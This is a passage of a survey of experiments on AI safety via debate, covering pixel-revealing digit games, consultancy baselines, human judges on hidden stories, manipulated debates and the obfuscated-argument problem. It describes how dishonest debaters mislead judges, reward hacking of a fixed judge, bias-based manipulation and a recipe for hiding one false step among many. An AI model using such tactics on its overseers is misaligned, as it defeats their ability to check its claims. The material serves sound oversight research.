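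The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen stroke pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates, because further training would have required giving it the right answers, which a debate is supposed to find. The debaters were also untrained and chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations of a game and favours moves that lead to good results. Before each move they tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would rule at the end of each one, which comes close to optimal play.

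In one game the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink.

The liar has to name a digit before any pixel appears and can't change it later. Irving and colleagues also tried the game without this commitment. In that version, the judge picked from all ten digits, and the liar won if the pick was wrong.

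| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit narrows what the honest debater has to disprove. If the image is a 4 and the liar has said 9, the honest debater can use every pixel to show where a 4 and a 9 differ. If the liar could switch, the same few pixels would have to make 4 look more likely than each of the other nine digits. Alice lost the vacation debate under the same rule because she replaced Alaska with Hawaii. The liar could still commit to the best available lie, since the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

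The gain in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% combines two effects. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between two when the lying debater had committed to a false digit in advance. With ten digits in both cases, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, and the rest of the gain came from the commitment.

Even with near-optimal play on both sides, the liar won on 11.1% of the images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because debaters can't reveal blank pixels, so an honest debater can't point to a gap where an 8 would have ink. Debate made errors rarer, but the remaining ones were systematic, like the judge's mistake about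 15 in the prime-counting debate. A liar can search for such errors, so the worst-case guarantee failed even in this simple setting.

The purpose of the scheme is to train a model on the results of debates, but this experiment did not include that step. Another team later rebuilt the game and added it. Their network saw the full image and guessed a digit, and they trained it towards that guess only if the guess won a debate. The network never saw a correct label, yet its accuracy ended up higher than the honest debater's win rate in those debates, probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out.

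### When there are too few pixels

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled the pixel game mathematically. In their model, the world is a list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing the true value of one feature, N times each. The judge updates correctly on each value but ignores that the debaters chose which values to show. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the judge reaches the correct answer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on one more feature, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

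Suppose the question is whether four switches are all on. They are, and each debater may reveal three things. The honest debater reveals three of the switches, while the liar reveals irrelevant facts about the room. If the judge assumes that any switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge ends up 50% confident that all four are on. If the judge assumes that switches are almost always off, the judge remains nearly certain that they are not all on. A liar can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that the honest debater must use a turn to explain away.

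Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping who goes first changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. In the digit game with four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. The large gap without commitment looks like a bad sign, but the team that rebuilt the game found that the advantage of moving second mostly disappeared when the debaters searched more thoroughly.

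A photograph has far more relevant pixels than any debate has turns. Kovařík and Carey therefore think debaters need to make high-level claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", and be held to them afterwards, which requires language.

### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play all three roles in such a game. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They can tell the judge anything they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per debate, and only the revealed pixels are guaranteed to be true. A random draw decides who has to lie, since otherwise both might prefer to be honest.

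Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the picture shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is no green there. If Bob insists that there is, Alice reveals a pixel at that spot and wins. If he agrees, he has to explain why the blade of grass is so short.

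One pixel is enough because a debater can use it to expose a false statement about any pixel's colour. Alice can state the colours of fifty pixels without revealing any of them. If even one statement is false, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he reveals nothing, he in effect admits that all fifty are true. As in the prime-counting debate, this inference works only if the opponent would notice a false statement and wants to win.

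Checking a pixel can settle a dispute about its colour, but not about what the colour means. A player who tried the game several times found that a single pixel could hardly ever settle whether an animal had whiskers. If the picture showed a black cat, the liar could claim that part of its chest was a dog's nose. Both debaters would agree that the pixel there was dark but disagree about what it was. The same player once argued honestly that a picture showed a tortoiseshell cat because dogs never have that colouring. The judge had to know this or take it on trust, and a liar could have invented a similar rule about dogs that no pixel would refute.

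Players at OpenAI found that the honest side usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which proposes debate experiments with people, explains why this is weak evidence. The judge can ask both debaters to name as many details as they can in fifteen seconds. An honest player can describe the picture, but a liar has to invent consistent details. This is hard for a person to do that quickly, but might not be for an AI. The OpenAI players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. Irving and colleagues left formal trials to later work, and nobody appears to have published one since.

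### Debate against a single adviser

The digit experiment compared debate with showing the judge random pixels, but no developer would train an AI that way. The realistic alternative is consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge without an opponent, possibly for a wrong answer.

A later remake of the digit experiment makes this comparison. It divides each image into 36 cells and lets the judge see four. In consultancy, the adviser names a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident of it. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower that confidence. The adviser is not rewarded for accuracy itself, so it names whichever class it can get the highest score for. In the first set of tests, the judge was again a fixed network trained on random evidence, and a computer calculated exactly optimal play.

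The table shows how often the adviser named the correct class. In the "whitened" images, the experimenters removed the simplest statistical differences between classes. In the last column, nobody selects evidence, and the answer is the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

| Images | Consultancy | Debate, four turns | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
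| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, whitened | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, whitened | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Colour photographs | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Colour photographs, whitened | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six sets of images. But on ordinary digits, an adviser with no opponent is already right 90.4% of the time, so most of the improvement over random evidence doesn't require a debate. Debate is never much better than the plain average, and it is worse on three of the six sets.

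The fixed judge is confidently wrong about some unusual sets of cells, and an adviser that can search every set will exploit these errors, which is reward hacking. In the experiments, the adviser's answers became less accurate as its search was strengthened from picking cells at random to picking the very best ones, by 3.1 points on digits and 22.8 on whitened digits. An opponent can spoil such a set by choosing half of its cells. This protection for a flawed judge is useful, but weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

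The experimenters then trained new judges on the evidence each protocol produced, so the judges could learn that this evidence had been selected. When these judges were also told the adviser's answer, debate no longer had an advantage. On digits, the adviser was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 94.1% in the best version of debate. On whitened clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. The judges had mostly learned to accept the adviser's answer and penalise it when the cells showed it was false. These judges were small networks, and a more capable one might make better use of an opponent.

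The remake also revealed a problem with letting both debaters give the same answer, which the 2018 rules allow. When both named their class at the start and were scored on the difference, the second debater often copied the first. The score was then zero whatever cells they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative ones. Judges who couldn't see the named classes reached about 58% accuracy on digits, no better than with random cells. The paper on the remake suggests that the second debater name a class only after all the evidence is out.

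### Evidence and arguments

As in the theorem's ideal debate, the debaters in the image games play optimally or nearly so, and the dispute can end in a fact that neither can fake. But the judge is limited in a different way. In the prime-counting debate, the judge knows what the numbers are and lacks only the time to test them all, whereas in the image games the judge could easily classify the picture if allowed to look at it.

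As the paper on the remake points out, a judge with unlimited computing power and a restricted view doesn't need arguments, because it can work out everything the evidence implies. Arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't process it. The remake also tested a minimal form of argument, in which the debaters could attach a symbol, 0 or 1, to each cell they revealed. They mostly used the symbols to repeat the adviser's answer, which the judge already knew, and accuracy changed by about a point at most. Four such symbols can't express much of an argument, so the result is weak evidence about debates in words.

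In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the debaters argued in words. They were models that can process both images and text, and the judge was a text-only model that read their descriptions of the image and two rounds of argument. Two models debated only when they disagreed, and each defended its own answer. On these disputed questions, the weakest of the four models was right 30.7% of the time on its own. The judge was right 46.5% of the time with that model as a lone consultant, and 59.3% of the time when it debated the other models. With the strongest model, the judge was right 59.9% of the time when it was a lone consultant and 60.5% when it debated, so adding an opponent helped mainly when the consultant was weak.

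This experiment is further from the theorem than the digit game because the judge couldn't check any pixels and no debater had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. The second difference means that the results concern honest mistakes more than deliberate deception. The judge also had more than four times as many weights as any of the debaters, so it may well have been the best reasoner of the three, even though it couldn't see the picture.

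To test whether debate helps with reasoning that the judge can't follow, experimenters need questions that are hard even when nothing is hidden from the judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried tasks with hidden text in 2019 and then settled on physics puzzles, partly because the puzzles use concepts that confuse the judge (*Writeup*). In one puzzle, the debaters argue about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

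## Human judges, reading comprehension and unfamiliar facts

Judges in the physics experiments could see the whole puzzle, and expert debates about these puzzles also produced long arguments whose flaw neither debater could find. Most later experiments with human judges used stories instead, because an experimenter can easily let the debaters read a story while keeping it from the judge.

The usual source is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its hard subset contains questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but readers with unlimited time got right.

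### Arguments alongside the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the first of these experiments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, and could also look through the story in that time.

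Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. With the story alone, judges were right 62.5–70.2% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had chosen the wrong option. Quotations raised accuracy to 72.3–74.0%. With both quotations and arguments it was 67.7–71.7%, so the arguments gave no benefit and may have done slight harm. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments, in some cases after finding them too misleading.

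The two arguments had been independent, so nobody had pointed out what was wrong with the misleading one. The group therefore added a round of rebuttals, described in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question was about an alien ship that has to deliver its human passengers unharmed, and the judge had to decide whether it was taking them to its master or to bounty hunters. The writer defending the bounty hunter answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

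This time the 16 judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group, and they had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. They abstained on 7–8% of questions. When the experimenters changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, judges gave about 4.9 right answers for every wrong one after the second round, whether or not they had seen arguments. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

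Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the null results, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. But the format lacked important parts of a debate. Judges couldn't ask questions, and the exchange stopped after one rebuttal from each side even if the disagreement was still open. Judges could also search the story themselves, so misleading arguments took time away from reading it. The results are evidence against giving a hurried reader a pair of short essays, but they are weaker evidence about debates that continue until a dispute is settled.

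### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the hard QuALITY questions but changed most of the rest. The judge never saw the story. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A session went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two answers, and states how likely each one is.
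2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. In later rounds, the judge comments or asks questions and the debaters reply in turn. Each reply has at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software has checked against the story.
4. After each round, the judge updates the probabilities and either continues or stops.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends at 80% scores about −0.42. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from continuing until they have seen most of the story.

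Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, with twice the space per round that one debater had. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was right. This is meant as a worst-case version of training by reward, in which a model has learned to argue for whatever the rater will accept. It is a harsh baseline because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, while a judge who always believed an ordinary model with 90% accuracy would be right 90% of the time.

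Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Critics thought a ten-point difference was small for a set-up that favours debate this much. The p-value was 0.04, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to about twenty points. Debate showed no advantage in the experiment's two other conditions, which used GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges there were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. The researchers also didn't collect all the data under the same circumstances. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, and the set of debaters changed in between.

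The researchers base their answer on an analysis of the mistakes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. More skill and patience could prevent both problems, and the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should become harder as consultants improve. It is therefore reasonable to expect the gap to widen, but dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would defeat the method.

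The GPT-4 result is weak evidence against debate because GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. As a debater, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did. As a consultant, it was so unconvincing when defending the wrong answer that judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended the right answer (74%). Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

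### More persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved debates between language models by selecting for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. There were three rounds, and debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit. As before, software marked which quotations were genuine.

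In the human part of the test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge, without access to the story.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

(The human figure in the last row comes from QuALITY's own readers.) For human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). The researchers were surprised that asking questions didn't make judges more accurate, since it should let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When they read finished debates, they were at least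 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

The experiment also tests the central claim of the 2018 paper, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among twenty debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection for persuasiveness, and rated them as chess players are rated. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. The judge was less accurate, however, with more persuasive consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar rise in judge accuracy when debaters gain skill through training.

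Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence about optimal play, which seems right. Earlier training had inclined the models to be honest, and they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers reduced this tendency by adjusting their prompts and choosing plausible wrong answers. Some of the honest side's advantage may still come from this tendency, which a model that had learned to deceive wouldn't have. Picking the best of sixteen attempts is also mild optimisation compared with training.

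### Finding evidence or weighing it

A judge who can't see the story lacks information, but could understand any paragraph of it. A debate might therefore help mainly because the debaters find the right paragraphs. Several of Khan and colleagues' results point this way:

- When they showed model judges only the quotations, accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together. Arguments alone gave the lowest accuracy.
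- In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.
- Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Parrish and colleagues' judges also benefited from quotations but not from arguments. In all of these experiments, a checked quotation is like a revealed pixel in the image games, because a debater can select it but can't fake it. Khan and colleagues say that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

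The opponent still matters, because the amount of evidence doesn't explain why judges do better with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more per round than the debaters did, and by the end had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. The consultants' judges still did worse, because a dishonest consultant leaves out the passages that would expose the lie, and an opponent quotes them. An opponent's help is useful because an AI system that has read far more than its supervisor could also exploit what the supervisor hasn't read. But experiments with a hidden story can't settle whether people can judge arguments about something they can see but can't follow, such as a long proof.

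### Judges who already have a view

The stories were fictional, so judges had no prior opinions about them. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. Real supervisors often start with a belief, and the 2018 paper had warned that a liar could exploit such a belief.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant, with access to reference sources. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and gave an answer before and after each one.

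| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy with a single adviser, but about half of that difference came from consultancy making them less accurate. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not significant. When a judge from either group started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

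This is a weaker test of prejudice than it looks, because the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start. Scepticism about the pandemic evidently did little to reduce people's accuracy on these claims, so the debates had little prejudice to correct.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built judges' false beliefs into the experiment. They chose ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general view, along with ten pairs of specific statements that follow from the two views. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half the judges held the false general view. The debaters were two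 copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text and whose only advantage over the judge was greater knowledge.

The 507 participants each judged one case in one of five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results favour debate, but the samples are small. The debate percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people, and 92 people flipping coins would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. Because the judges started below chance, anything that made them doubt their first answer would have pushed accuracy up towards 50%. The two groups also started ten points apart, which makes their gains harder to compare, and their final scores differ by only nine points.

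Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time (interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% before, but the difference from chance wasn't significant. If the result held up, it would be important because it would mean that people had corrected the underlying belief.

Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than group discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people and gave confident ones more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards stayed at about 62–63%.

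The same debates gave mixed results with models as judges:

| Judge, with no belief planted | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so a debate could add little to what they knew but could still mislead them. The human judges started at 41%, so the contrast in the paper's title partly reflects different starting points.

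Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold the false general view. Debate helped some of these misinformed judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched 17.7% of the time. Adding more copies of the same model didn't help, though discussion improved accuracy in panels of seven that mixed models.

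### Manipulated debates

If judges respond to style, training will teach debaters style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this directly. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate who was guilty, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the stories. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, in one of four ways:

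- anchoring, which uses early information to frame what follows
- verbosity, which makes the case longer
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw men
- jargon, which makes the speaker sound like an expert

The researchers manipulated the correct side in some versions and the incorrect side in others. This gave 64 manipulated debates and 4 unmanipulated ones, and each of 369 people judged one debate.

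Manipulation moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If a plain debate would split the judges evenly, this would give the manipulated side about 58.6% of the verdicts. The estimate pools cases where the manipulated side was right with cases where it was wrong. The four techniques had estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, so the experiment doesn't show which of them work.

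Two features of the design affect how far the result generalizes. Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six language models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on a model, and unselected ones might have a smaller effect. This screening isn't unrealistic, since training a debater would also select for what works. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, which isolates the effect of the manipulation but means that the opponent never responded to it. In the debate game, the opponent is supposed to point out a straw man. Doing so might help, since the 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

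Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same speaking order in all its versions, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder.

### Which premises the experiments test

| Experiment | Human judges | Main result | Premise it tests |
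|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | No gain from arguments | Opposing arguments help a judge who is short of time |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | No gain from rebuttals | A rebuttal exposes a misleading argument |
| Michael and colleagues | Drawn from 19 participants | 84%, against 74% with a consultant | An opponent reveals what a lone adviser hides |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 88%, against 78% with a consultant | Truth gains as debaters become more persuasive |
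| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 70.1%, against 60.0% with a consultant | Debate works on judges who already have a view |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 in five conditions | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after | Debate corrects false beliefs without a hidden text |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 8.6-point shift towards the manipulated side | Verdicts depend on the case and not on its style |

The theorem's guarantee covers every dishonest strategy, and none of these experiments comes close to searching for the best one. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work, noting that they assigned the statements their debaters defended, so the results concern average cases. A model free to choose its own claims could look for those that people are most likely to get wrong.

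The experiments also leave out the narrowing of a dispute to one small step, which in theory lets a weak judge settle a very large question, as in the prime-counting debate. Here the judges read the whole exchange and decided which side had made the better case. Khan and colleagues note this difference from the 2018 proposal and find it encouraging that judging whole transcripts already works. But a 5,000-word story is short enough that a few quotations can often settle the question, so the debaters never had to break a long chain of reasoning into steps and find the one that fails.

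## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

At OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, Barnes and colleagues tried to test debate on questions that need several steps of reasoning. People who knew physics debated puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that take careful thought but little mathematics, in front of judges who knew less physics. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers avoided questions whose answers rest on observation alone. They had trouble with one about slinkies, because videos showed what a slinky does but nobody on the team could explain why.

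At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. Barnes and colleagues planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them statistically with baselines. But the debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour doing so and deliberating. The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. In the theory, honesty has a systematic advantage, and the team wanted one large enough to be obvious in practice. They could also check such a target quickly, change the rules and try again.

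### Evasion and structured recursion

In free-text debates, the honest debater couldn't keep the dispute on the weak point. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections each side had answered.

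The team replaced free text with rounds:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each lists objections to the other's argument.
3. The debater who made the argument concedes or challenges each objection.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides who won the last round. That settles the whole debate.

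This applies the narrowing from the prime-counting debate to ordinary language. It doesn't specify who chooses the subject in step 4. A judge could only guess, and a dishonest debater who could choose freely could return to the same pointless question forever. Under later rules, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the error is earns those points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no error to find.

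The way debates handled probabilities also had to change. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the dishonest one reports 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. The team therefore scored the stated probabilities with a rule that rewards accuracy, and intended to train debaters to maximize their average score rather than their number of wins.

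### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Short claims are ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg with a bubble in it, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, the debater took "the iceberg" to mean only the ice. If the opponent denied that the water would spill over, the debater took it to mean the ice and the air together. Each half of the argument was defensible under one meaning, but neither meaning made both halves true. The honest debater could explain this, but not reliably within 250 characters to a judge new to the subject.

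The team's answer was cross-examination. A copy of the debater is saved when they make a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks whichever half of the argument is false under that meaning; otherwise, the opponent quotes the contradiction to the judge.

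Developers can save a copy of a model but not of a person, so the human debaters had to approximate the rule. For example, whenever an answer surprised the opponent, they went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there.

In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. In NEXP, every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. The halving argument for PSPACE works only if the memory contents that Alice writes down are short enough for the judge to read. If they are too long, she can only describe them vaguely, and she can change what she meant after Bob picks a half. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice for any single digit of the memory. Her answers commit her to one complete record, even though nobody writes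 it out.

This result holds only if Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer. The team hoped to ensure this by running both debaters on one network with shared activations. The researchers also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater has an incentive to surprise one copy of itself while coordinating with others. That would be a serious gap, since the method's guarantee is about play at equilibrium.

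By August 2020 the rules seemed good enough to test adversarially. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Screened judges would have five minutes to review the final round.

### One false step among thousands

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they couldn't fix by changing the rules of debate. A dishonest debater can often support a false conclusion with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find.

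The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two very large primes, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater can show that such factors exist without finding them, by giving the result of a fast test and a proof that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater denies that there are any factors. If there were, the smaller one would lie below the square root of RSA-2048. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and claims:

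1. There is no factor up to X.
2. There is no factor between X and the square root.

One of these is false, but if the dishonest debater chooses X well, they look equally likely to be true. The honest debater can only reply that one of them must be wrong. The range contains about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers, so it takes about 1,024 halvings to reach a single number that the judge can test. Picking the false half every time would amount to factoring RSA-2048, and an honest debater who guesses has a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of doing so.

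Bob won the prime-counting debate because he had already counted all the primes. Barnes and colleagues describe what happens when he can't. Suppose both debaters can count primes exactly only in short intervals and have to estimate the count in longer ones. Alice overstates the total by eight and, at every split, divides the excess evenly between the two halves so that neither looks wrong. After twenty splits there are about a million short intervals, with roughly eight errors among them. If Bob has to guess at every split, he finds an error in about one of every 130,000 debates.

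Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for using the method beyond arithmetic. The dishonest debater finds a related claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both statements in the same way.

In logical form, let F be the false answer and A a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. To defend these, the dishonest debater brings in two more unsettled statements, B and C:

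| Claim | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "B implies A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "A implies F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "C implies that A implies F", then "A implies F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is 75% likely to be true. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, each about 99.9% likely to be true.

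One of the physics debates shows that this can happen without formal logic. The question was which of two pipes would squirt water further, and Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which states that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. The principle assumes that no energy is lost, so it couldn't explain a difference that only friction could cause. The argument had to contain a mistake, but on the honest side Barnes couldn't find it. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but the rules were meant to spare the judge from weighing one large argument against another.

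### What the judge sees

The judge can't reject an argument just because the opponent suspects a hidden error, since a dishonest debater can claim to suspect one in an honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who says it is probably sound, and an opponent who says it is wrong somewhere but can't say where. Checking a few steps rarely distinguishes the two cases, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too. If one of 1,024 steps is false, ten random checks miss it 99% of the time.

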